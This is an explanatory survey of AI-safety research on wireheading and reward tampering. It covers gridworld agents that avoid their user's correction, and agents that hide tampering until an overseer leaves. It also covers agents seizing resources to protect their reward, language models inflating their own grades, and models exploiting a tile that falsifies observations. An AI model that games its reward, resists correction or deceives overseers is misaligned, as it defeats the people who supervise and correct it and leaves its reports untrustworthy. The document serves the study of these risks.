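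The ignorant agent has no preference between changing itself and not changing. The robot in the table expects to carry on cleaning after the switch, so it has no reason to avoid the switch and might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers who picture the agent as separate from its world will typically build agents of this kind.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself into versions that are also optimal by its original function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later version might behave badly in situations that never arise.

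The 2016 result for realistic agents improves on an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard had assumed that an agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its value, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. Under that assumption, even an ignorant agent doesn't modify itself, because it sees no gain. The 2016 result holds however the agent chooses between options of equal value.

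Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command and then only has to make sure nobody restores the old function. A realistic agent sees that its future self would no longer care which moves it made and would win fewer games, so it keeps playing. But a realistic agent might still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, which would feed its utility function false input without changing the function itself.

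### Gathering rocks or diamonds

The realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is any good. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show the consequences in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks around a small grid, and its reward at each step depends on what is in a goal area:

r_t = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

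Each parameter of the reward function is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead. Passing the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values, and standing on a parameter's tile flips that parameter. The designers rely on the agent to pass the user's tile and stay off the parameter tiles, but nothing forces it to do either.

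An agent that optimises its current reward function may change its plans when the function changes. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after meeting the user, push them out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). A *TI-considering* agent foresees such reversals and plans around them, as the realistic agent of 2016 does. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it will always pursue its current function. The table shows what an optimal agent of each type does. Its numbers are for a goal area with room for all three objects.

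| Agent | What it does | Reward per step by its own function at the end | Reward per step by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent counts whatever reward it will receive. Rocks already earn +1, so the agent only has to flip the diamond parameter and stay away from the user, who would set the rock parameter back to −1. By the user's standards, one diamond doesn't make up for two rocks.

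The TI-considering agent judges every plan by the faulty function it started with. If it meets the user, its later self will deliver the diamond and no rocks, which the faulty function scores at −1 per step. If it flips the diamond parameter, its later self will gather everything, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If it leaves the parameters alone and avoids the user, it will gather only rocks and score 2. It therefore chooses the last plan, which avoids the user's correction, and does worse than the standard agent by the intended function.

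The TI-ignoring agent also first plans to gather rocks. It assumes it will carry out this plan whether or not it meets the user, so it sees no benefit in a detour to avoid her. Once it has passed her, its current reward function rewards diamonds, and it makes a new plan.

This agent doesn't seek correction, though. If the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks and never visit her. It would also walk over any parameter tile on its shortest path. Its objective is essentially the same as that of the ignorant agent, whose indifference the 2016 paper treated as a risk of self-damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

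They derived these outcomes by working out what optimal agents would do, and did not train agents to check them.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues claim that a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning its reward function is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no such goal. Both claims require the reward function to be *private* and *state-based*, and the first also requires it to be *uninformative*. Each condition corresponds to arrows missing from the causal diagram, and each can fail in practice.

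Even an agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function may have a reason to edit that function if other people or machines can read it and respond to it. Suppose a neighbour lends her mop to any robot whose reward function includes her hallway. A cleaning robot whose current function counts only its owner's floor might add the hallway to get the mop, which would help it clean that floor. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

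A reward function is state-based if the reward it gives at each moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on which reward function is then in memory. A designer might break this condition by adding a bonus that the robot receives whenever the function in memory at the time rates the floor as clean. The robot's current function would then favour installing one that calls every floor clean, so judging plans by the current function would no longer remove the reason to wirehead.

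The third condition requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world will change. Suppose the owner resets any altered parameter as soon as she gets home, and the robot would benefit from knowing when she is home because she tracks in mud. A TI-considering robot might alter a parameter just to see whether she resets it. A TI-ignoring robot has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never look at its later reward functions.

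### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The TI-considering agent resists improvements to its reward function, and the TI-ignoring agent never anticipates them. A designer might prefer an agent that treats its goal as provisional and tries to find out what people want.

This gives the agent a new way to cheat. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values as they develop, somewhat as children do, and sets out conditions under which such an agent has a motive to influence which values it learns. Suppose the cleaning robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the kitchen or the hall cleaned, and gives the kitchen a probability of 0.6. Cleaning the room she wants is worth 4 if it is the kitchen, which is hard to clean, and 9 if it is the hall, which is easy. Cleaning the wrong room is worth nothing.

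If the robot asks her and does as she says, it can expect 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. If it believes any answer, however obtained, it can expect 9 by pestering her until she says "the hall". A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can't change what it expects to learn on average. Under such a process, a forced answer leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The robot's best option after pestering her is then to clean the hall, which is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so it can expect 2.4 more from asking honestly.

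Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward, R(s_t; Θ*), and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about Θ*. It can't tamper with Θ*, because Θ* is a fact about what the user wants, not a number in memory. If conditions like the three above hold for the user's data, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

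It is difficult to specify what the agent should count as evidence. The agent needs a rule for how likely the user is to say something, given what she wants (Θ*) and what the agent has done to her. It never observes Θ*, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that people act roughly rationally, choosing better options more often than worse ones. But someone the agent has manipulated may not act this way. With a bad rule, the agent may treat an answer given under pressure like any other and confidently learn the wrong goal. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

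The other approach uses a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and judges its actual behavior by that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the user achieves nothing, because it doesn't change the reward function that the harmless policy would have produced.

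This design avoids the need for a hand-written rule about evidence, but the agent has to predict what would have happened if it had followed the harmless policy. It can learn to do so only if the way the user makes updates is stable and is the same whether or not the agent follows that policy. The agent may also disregard a correction that the harmless policy would not have prompted. Suppose a robot's harmless policy is to stay in its charging dock. The robot goes out and scratches the parquet, and its owner changes the reward routine to penalise scratches. The robot ignores this update because its owner would not have made it if the robot had stayed in its dock.

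Both kinds of learner can require a lot of computation, and both may go too far to get information. An agent that gains nothing by distorting the user's answers may still interrogate her forcefully to get accurate ones. But an agent that allows for several possible goals may be more careful about side effects than one that is sure of a single goal.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with TI-ignoring, so that the agent ignores the possibility that someone might replace its learning process. The agent would then have no reason to prevent a replacement, and if the learning went wrong, the user could swap in a process that keeps the current reward function.

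### Using reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter propose a related design, value reinforcement learning, that keeps the ordinary reward signal. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, u*, and tries to maximise u*. That alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can tamper with the evidence.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess-playing agent that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can also set its own reward. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. The first gives a loss −1 and has probability 2/3, and the second gives a loss +1 and has probability 1/3. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward to 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing is good and value the result at 1. They prove that, without a further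 constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

The constraint they add compares two predictions about each state s that an action might lead to:

- B(r | s): how likely the agent is to receive reward r in state s
- C(r | s): how likely it is that the true utility of s is r, given what the agent currently believes about u*

The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every reward and every state that the action could bring about. Losing and setting the reward to 1 fails the test, because the agent is certain to receive 1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss is really worth 1. With the constraint in place, the value of an action a reduces to

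V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over all states s and candidate functions u, and B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to s. The reward no longer appears in the formula. In the chess example, an honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the neutral position's 0, so the agent avoids losing. The designer never has to list which actions count as wireheading.

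Everitt and Hutter also tried the constrained agent in their toy experiment with 20 states, where the ordinary reward maximiser always fixed its reward at 3. The constrained agent started with ten candidate utility functions and worked out how likely each was from its reward predictions in two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, only actions that led to states with an intact reward passed the test.

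The design depends on B and C agreeing wherever nobody has tampered. If they disagree there, the constraint will forbid actions that involve no tampering. In a model with ten functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough to match the two distributions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to match them for larger or infinite sets of functions, and whether an approximate match would be enough. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not one that learns over time.

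Some tampering also passes the test. The chess player may lock its reward at 0 in the neutral position, since both candidates assign 0 there. It gains nothing by this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't tamper without a reason.

### Resistance, bad rewards and training

Protecting the present reward function can cause harm when that function is wrong, as with the robot whose scoring routine mistakes a white rug for clean floor. If that robot is TI-considering, it has as much reason to avoid the manufacturer's patch as an ordinary reward maximiser does. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, which will resist if their designers got the initial utility function wrong and try to change it.

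They also point out that a realistic agent may remove its own ability to learn. If the agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, each lesson makes its future self worse by the standards of its present function. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Everitt and Hutter avoid the first problem by having the agent maximise utility according to what it will believe after it has learned. A LessWrong discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, suggests why a general fix is hard to find. When a past self gets its way over later ones, people call it "forward thinking" if they approve of its values and "self-sabotage" if they don't, but the agent's calculations look the same in both cases.

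A TI-ignoring robot would accept the patch, but it would keep covering the floor with rugs until the patch arrived. None of these designs can make a bad reward function good, and Everitt and colleagues say that specifying a good one remains a problem even when the agent has no reason to tamper.

Learning the goal from people helps only if the agent can't change the people. Demski and Garrabrant note that an observation-utility agent could have a reason to drug them to make its job easier. Under direct learning, a drug given today doesn't alter what the user wanted yesterday, but the designer must have defined the goal by those earlier wishes. If the designer instead defined it as whatever the user wants at the time, the agent could satisfy her wishes by changing them.

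All of these results also assume an agent that predicts the consequences of its plans and scores them with an explicit function. A programmer can write such a planner for a small gridworld, but a large neural network trained on reward may contain nothing that corresponds to Θ_k. And as with the two C++ rules, training without any tampering does not favour one objective over the other.

The choice of learning algorithm may have effects that designers don't intend. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering, and Q-learning TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next, so the estimate reflects anything that changes the agent's later behaviour. Q-learning instead uses whichever next action currently looks best, even if the agent doesn't take it. But in their usual form, both algorithms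 learn from the reward numbers they receive, and neither would rescore the results with an earlier reward function unless a programmer made it do so.

Training might also produce an agent that doesn't pursue reward. If the robot came to care about clean tiles before it knew it had a reward cell, it would judge a plan to edit the cell by its effect on the tiles and reject the plan, even though no one designed it to. But training could just as easily have made it care about dark patches instead. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to turn their principles into practical learning algorithms and test whether the resulting agents leave their rewards alone when they are able to tamper with them.

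## Which routes become likelier as agents grow more capable

Majha and colleagues expect wireheading to become more likely as people build more intelligent agents. In a footnote, they support this with a list of learning systems that gamed their objectives. The list shows that such systems exploit flawed reward functions, but not that more intelligent ones edit their own memory, so the claim needs a separate argument. An agent will wirehead if four things are true:

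1. It can reach memory that holds some part of its reward computation.
2. It can work out what an edit to that memory would do.
3. It chooses its actions by the reward it will actually receive.
4. The edit brings in more reward than the task does, after counting the cost of making the edit.

More capable agents are better at getting access to the memory that computes their reward and at predicting what an edit to it will do. A more capable robot can open a maintenance port that an earlier model could not, and can read a line of code and see what changing it would do. People also give capable agents more access, because an agent that can edit files and run programs is more useful.

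Whether an agent chooses actions by the reward it will receive depends on its design or training. Even a very capable planner has no reason to replace its current reward function if it uses that function to judge every future. Capability partly determines whether editing the memory yields more reward than doing the task, but greater capability can favor either option.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

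Suppose the cleaning robot's reward cell has a clip at 1, and cleaning earns 0.6 per step. Reaching and making a lasting edit takes 8 steps with no reward, and every step after that pays 1. The robot plans m steps ahead and counts each step equally, so cleaning is worth 0.6m and editing is worth m − 8. Editing wins if

m > 8 / (1 − 0.6) = 20

Planning further ahead can be enough to make a robot edit the memory that computes its reward, even if its access, knowledge and objective stay the same. For example, a cleaning robot that looks 15 steps ahead expects a total reward of 7 from editing and 9 from cleaning, so it cleans. If it looks 30 steps ahead, it expects 22 from editing and 18 from cleaning, so it edits.

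More generally, if the edit takes d steps and honest work gives a reward of w per step, the robot has to look more than d / (1 − w) steps ahead to prefer the edit. A more capable robot may find a quicker way to the memory, which lowers d, but it may also clean better, which raises w.

| Robot | Steps to make the edit | Reward per step from cleaning | Editing wins if the robot looks further than |
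|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.6 | 20 steps |
| Finds a quicker way to the memory | 2 | 0.6 | 5 steps |
| Cleans better | 8 | 0.9 | 80 steps |
| Does both | 2 | 0.9 | 20 steps |

The two improvements cancel out in the last row, so a general gain in ability doesn't have to make editing more attractive when the clip is in place. Without the clip, skill at the task hardly matters, because a single edited reward can be larger than the total reward from a lifetime of cleaning.

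A short-sighted robot may also wirehead because it happens to come near the memory. The robot that looks 15 steps ahead won't set out for the memory from 8 steps away. But if cleaning brings it within 5 steps, editing is worth at least 10 and cleaning is still worth 9, so it makes the edit.

Designers often choose how far ahead an agent looks. A short horizon would prevent some wireheading, but it would also rule out useful long-term plans such as fetching a mop. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that reward hacking, including tampering, may become more severe with agents that act over longer timescales or have more complicated reward functions.

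### Experiments with a blue tile

Aslanides built the original version of the blue-tile simulation in AIXIjs, his software for running approximations of AIXI. In his version, the blue tile raises all the agent's later rewards to the maximum. In the run he describes, the agent planned six steps ahead and at first searched for the dispenser, the tile that gives reward. When the blue tile came within six steps, the agent went straight there instead. Afterwards it no longer pursued anything useful, because every action gave the maximum reward.

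Majha and colleagues extended this demonstration to routes 2, 3 and 4 by changing what the blue tile does. Their grids were 7 to 20 tiles on each side. The agent received a small penalty for moving and a large one for bumping into a wall, and a dispenser gave a high reward with a fixed probability. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead. When the planning horizon was long enough, the agents wireheaded consistently.

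This fits the argument from planning horizons, but the experiment's design guaranteed most of the other conditions. The agent was built to maximise reward, and the blue tile gave far more reward than any dispenser could, at least under route 1. The agent also knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the dispenser's position. Under every route, as with the falsified images, the tile made all the edits.

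Looking further ahead also takes more computing power. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of 6 moves and nearly 17 million sequences of 12. The AIXIjs planner samples possible futures (600 by default), and Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon by itself did little to improve how well it performed in an ordinary search for the dispenser. The planner needs exponentially more samples to plan accurately over a longer horizon. An agent may therefore fail to wirehead because it looks too few steps ahead, or because it examines too few of the paths within its horizon.

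Majha and colleagues did not report how often the agents wireheaded, or at which horizons, so their results can't show how quickly wireheading increases with planning ability. They did not test routes 5 and 6. Each simulation allowed only one kind of edit, so the agents never had to choose between routes.

### Comparing the six routes

The routes differ in how much an agent needs to use them and in what it gives up by using them. The table compares them for a cleaning robot whose unmodified scoring routine gives a reward of at most 1 per step.

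| Route | Access needed | What the robot has to know | Highest reward per step | What the robot loses sight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward value | The reward cell, just before the learning algorithm reads it | Where the number is and when to change it | Whatever the cell allows | Nothing |
| 2. Reward function | The scoring code | How to change the code without breaking it | Whatever the cell allows | Nothing |
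| 3. Observation | The stored camera image | Which image scores highest | 1 | The floor, unless it keeps a true copy |
| 4. Observation function | The camera software or the lens | How to make the camera produce that image | 1 | The floor, unless it has another view |
| 5. Belief | The stored probabilities | How its memory represents a clean tile | 1 | Which tiles are dirty |
| 6. Belief-update function | The code that revises beliefs | How that code works | 1 | Which tiles are dirty, however much it looks |

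Majha and colleagues number the routes but don't rank them by likelihood, so any ranking is an inference from these differences. Routes 1 and 2 look best for a reward maximiser with access to all its memory, because they give at least as much reward as the others and leave the robot's view of the world intact. Clipping the cell's value removes the difference in reward, but the robot would still have some reason to prefer these routes because they leave it better informed.

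An agent with less access would probably start with its sensors. The cleaning robot can use its arm to hold a photograph in front of its camera, which requires no write access or knowledge of programming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the similar example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. As agents become able to read and change their own code, they should become more likely to target the reward value and the reward function. Replacing the function takes more skill than changing the value, but the robot only has to do it once.

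If designers protect everything else, a capable robot whose reward depends on its beliefs may only be able to wirehead by editing those beliefs. A designer can put the reward cell and the scoring code in memory that the robot can't write to, but a robot that learns has to keep changing its beliefs. Editing beliefs still looks like the least attractive route. In a neural network, the robot would first have to find the pattern that stands for a clean tile, and the false belief would then interfere with its plans.

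The most likely route depends on the defences as well as the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the learner claims are highly rewarding but a person would rate as poor. This could make it much harder for the learner to fool the reward agent with false images. But the reward agent would have to be more powerful than the learner, in what the paper calls "a somewhat subtle sense", so improving only the learner could undo the protection.

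### Why an advanced agent would test its reward channel

An agent that knows nothing about its memory at first might still discover that editing it pays. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make this case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, the source of the earlier argument that no observation can refute the wireheading interpretation of reward. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind it:

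1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think up explanations of how its environment works at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the idea that its goal concerns the physical signal, such as the number in a memory cell.
4. It can test that idea against the intended one at little cost.
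5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The cleaning robot might attribute its past rewards to the clean tiles or to the number in the memory cell. It can test which explanation is right by editing the cell while the floor is dirty. If its reward depends on the number, the robot has found a source of full reward. If not, it has only lost some cleaning time.

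The earlier figures give an idea of when this test is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the robot gives to the second explanation. The edit takes 8 steps and pays 1 per step if that explanation is right. If it is wrong, the robot goes straight back to earning 0.6. The test then pays if the robot looks more than

m = 8 + 12/q

steps ahead. This is 20 steps if the robot is certain, 128 if q is 0.1 and 1,208 if q is 0.01. A robot that looks further ahead will test less likely explanations, which gives capability another way to increase wireheading.

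Cohen names several conditions under which the assumptions could fail. An agent that has only ever played chess on simulated boards might strongly favour the idea that reward comes from winning, because an explanation that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell is much more complicated. An agent that cares only about the near future may decide the test is not worth running, and one that has stopped learning can't run it at all. Designers might also seal the agent in with a human operator, with tripwires that end the session if anything threatens the seal, so that the agent can't interfere with how it gets its reward.

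He expects most developers to give up these protections because they will want agents that plan for the long term, keep learning and act in the real world. He estimates a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails in every such agent that people run without trying to avoid the problem. This figure rests on personal judgements that he deliberately biases towards optimism. By "sufficiently advanced" he means able to take over the world if it wanted to, and he doesn't claim that merely human-level AI would be this dangerous. The argument therefore concerns agents above a very high threshold of capability and doesn't predict a steady rise in wireheading among weaker ones.

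Cohen calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world and already know their reward function. Such an agent doesn't need to include the function in its model, so it won't predict that its actions could change the function. In effect, it uses current-reward-function optimisation, which leaves routes 3 and 4 open. Cohen's argument therefore implies that those two routes matter more than route 2 for these agents.

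### Protecting the reward afterwards

A robot that already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step can still try to make that reward last. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. The article compares this to heroin addiction, except that the agent can still plan well and might therefore eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

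Clipping the reward doesn't remove the agent's incentive to acquire more resources. Once the reward no longer depends on the task, even a tiny increase in the chance of keeping it is worth having, and the agent has no better use for its resources. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people as threats to the camera that more energy could always reduce further. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all usable energy. This conclusion assumes that the agent could win that contest and that it cares about the distant future, because an agent that discounts heavily has little to gain from stopping an asteroid a century from now.

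The clip matters more before the edit, when the agent still has reward to lose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that can either make paperclips or use its reward terminal to enter a new reward function that gives 10^10000 per step. The new reward is so large that the agent will fight the people who would try to stop it, even if it estimates only a 1% chance of winning. Suppose the cleaning robot had to fight its owner for access to its memory, and would never get any reward again if it lost. With the clip at 1, it would need a better than 60% chance of winning for the fight to be worthwhile, however far ahead it looked. If the edit gave 1,000 per step and the robot looked 30 steps ahead, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

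A capable agent may also delay tampering with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent expecting people to shut it down for tampering would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take control. The prospect of tampering later would give it reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

An agent that waits to tamper with its reward could mislead an observer. Suppose a cleaning robot plans 40 steps ahead, and its owner will switch it off for good if she sees it approach the memory that computes its reward. She leaves on a long trip in 10 steps. Going for the memory at once earns nothing, and cleaning for all 40 steps earns a reward of 24. Cleaning until she leaves and then editing the memory earns 6 + 22 = 28. For the first 10 steps, the robot behaves exactly like one that would never tamper. A less capable robot that didn't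 foresee her reaction would head for the memory at once, and she would catch it. Observed wireheading could therefore fall as agents become more capable, even if their reasons for it stay the same.

### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

These reasons apply only to an agent that chooses actions based on the reward it will receive. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training usually won't produce such an agent if the method adjusts a policy directly in response to reward, without planning through a model of the world. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

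According to Turner, reward changes an agent to make it more likely to repeat what led to the reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. A press strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them. Turner questions why anyone would expect those thoughts in particular, since a robot trained in a blue room could just as well come to care about blue walls.

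One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it didn't produce people who care above all about passing them on. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets reward exactly when it bins rubbish, selection can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants rubbish in bins.

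On Turner's account, greater capability can make wireheading less likely. A robot that cares about binning rubbish and understands its reward button can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and neglect the rubbish. It therefore leaves the button alone, for the same reason that the realistic agent keeps its utility function. The danger comes earlier, when a robot can reach the button but can't yet predict what pressing it would do. An accidental press could start a habit, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands the consequences.

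One reply to Turner concerns the training algorithm rather than the goals of the agent it produces. If the reward computation is part of the world, some possible policies edit it and can get more reward than any policy that doesn't. A training algorithm that searches well enough should find those policies, even if the agent cared about something else early in training.

The harder the edit is to find, the stronger the search must be. Suppose the edit takes one exact sequence of 8 moves, with four choices for each. An agent moving at random would find it about once in 65,536 tries. A million tries would produce about 15 successes, and each would make the agent more likely to repeat the sequence. If the sequence had 16 moves, the chance would fall to about one in 4.3 billion per try. An agent that plans with an accurate model could find either sequence without first carrying it out. Turner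 accepts that AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, would wirehead, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like AIXI. He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing a learner will find the best policy don't apply to agents that explore selectively, as any agent in the real world must.

Cohen's essay answers objections like Turner's with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to use its early rewards to work out where reward comes from, and then act to get more. Cohen argues that an agent that does well across many environments must be able to seek reward deliberately. He expects that an agent that found this strategy useful in new games would try it elsewhere too. He concedes that an agent that only plays chess could get excellent rewards just by trying to win.

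The example shows that broad competence requires learning from reward, but not that the agent must value reward. A player can treat the score as evidence of what counts as success in each game without wanting to change the number in its memory. Broader training removes some alternatives to valuing reward, because reward may be the only thing that a maze, a sonnet and a video game have in common. Turner acknowledges this, but replies that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that value each rewarded activity.

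Turner and Cohen also disagree about what people's behaviour implies for agents. Turner believes that people learn most of their values through reinforcement, and that those values are why they don't usually wirehead. Cohen objects that people are born with many drives, such as sexual attraction, which appears before any experience could have rewarded it. If so, people's limited interest in stimulating their own reward systems is weak evidence about an agent whose only source of goals is reward. Turner expects trained agents to care about reward a little, but not primarily.

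He does not settle what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Unlike his rubbish-collecting robot, a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about machines that seek it, before it receives any. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

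## Evidence from language-model agents that can change their own scores

A language model that writes 1.0 into a results file has not necessarily raised its reward. That depends on what happens to the number afterwards. In experiments with language models, a score can do three things:

- **Train the model.** A training algorithm reads the score and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring output becomes more likely.
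- **Select a version.** The weights stay the same, but a program keeps or copies the versions of an agent that score well.
- **Appear in a file.** People may read the score, but the agent stays the same whatever it is.

Only a score that trains the model is a reward in the usual sense. A score used to choose between versions of an agent works like the Worth entries in Eurisko, which helped determine what heuristics ran. If the score is only recorded in a file, raising it affects neither training nor selection. The model may still raise it because the prompt asks for a high score, or because earlier training rewarded similar behaviour. A test of this kind can show that a model can and will edit its score, but not that reward drove it to do so.

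Most of these experiments place a language model inside a harness, which is code that runs the model, gives it tools and memory, and records its results. An evaluator, which may be a script, a set of tests or another model, then scores the work. The evaluator is often in the same folder as the work, where the agent can edit it.

### Models that grade themselves during training

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion weights) and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion), control over the reward used to train them. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how much it overlapped with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

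| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check of the answer |
| Honest | Yes, from 0 to 1 | An outside check of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes, from 0 to 1 | The model's own grade |

The training algorithm treated the answer and its grade as a single output and compared each reward with a running average. If the reward was higher than the average, the algorithm made the model more likely to produce that output again. Under Selfgrade, a poor summary with a grade of 1 therefore got as much reinforcement as a good summary with the same grade.

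On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05 on the outside check. Under Control, both figures were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the difference of 0.37 comes from letting the self-grade set the reward.

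The models overrated their summaries by 0.55 even when this gained them nothing, so a high self-grade is weak evidence of wireheading without a comparison like this one. On sentiment and arithmetic, where the right answer is clearer, inflation under Honest was close to zero or negative. Under Selfgrade it was about 0.20 on sentiment.

### An edit that is always available

Africa and Ting also prove a result about when wireheading is the best policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action, a_w, always brings an expected reward of 1. Actions that do the task bring at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. If a_w is available in every state, then for every task action a and every discount factor γ below 1,

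Q*(s, a_w) − Q*(s, a) ≥ 1 − r_task

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that always chooses a_w gets 1 / (1 − γ), the highest possible return. An agent that does the task for one step and then acts optimally gets at most r_task + γ / (1 − γ). The difference between these two values is 1 − r_task. For a cleaning robot with an average task reward of 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the two returns are 10 and 9.6.

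The result depends on the assumption that a_w is always available. The cleaning robot that needed eight steps to reach its memory made the edit only if it looked more than 20 steps ahead. If the edit takes no time, even a robot that maximizes only its next reward will make it. A model that grades itself always has a_w available because it writes a grade in every round, but an agent that must first find its evaluator and work out how to change it does not.

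The result predicts inflated grades but not worse answers. A model under Selfgrade produces its answer and its grade together, so an excellent summary graded 1 earns as much as nonsense graded 1. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward that add up. But accuracy didn't affect the reward in this condition, so Mistral may just have kept a skill it already had.

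### Is self-grading wireheading or gaming?

Africa and Ting count grade inflation as wireheading. It fits route 3 because, in their formal model, the language model directly chooses its grade, which is an observation that the reward function reads.

The case for calling it specification gaming is that nothing in the reward computation changed. The designers wrote a program to return the model's grade as its reward, and it did so. The model also had permission to write the grade, as Metoyer's maze agents had permission to reset their needs.

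A false grade is closer to wireheading if the designers relied on the grade to track the quality of the answer, because it breaks that connection. Either way, the experiment tests something easier than breaking into a reward cell. It shows that ordinary training produces a false report when the model only has to write a different number, but not that a model would search for where its reward is stored.

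Separating the grade from the reward removes this incentive, but others may remain. If people use the self-grades to decide which model to deploy, a model that understands this could inflate them to influence the decision. The experiment didn't test this, and Africa and Ting expect it only of models with more awareness of their situation.

### False observations in a text gridworld

In the self-grading experiment, the false observation was a number the model wrote. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on older gridworlds, including one that lets the agent falsify what it sees. In this gridworld, Tomato Watering, the agent's observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden reward counts those that really are. One tile makes all the tomatoes look watered. Using the tile is closest to route 4, since it changes how the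 garden appears from then on.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
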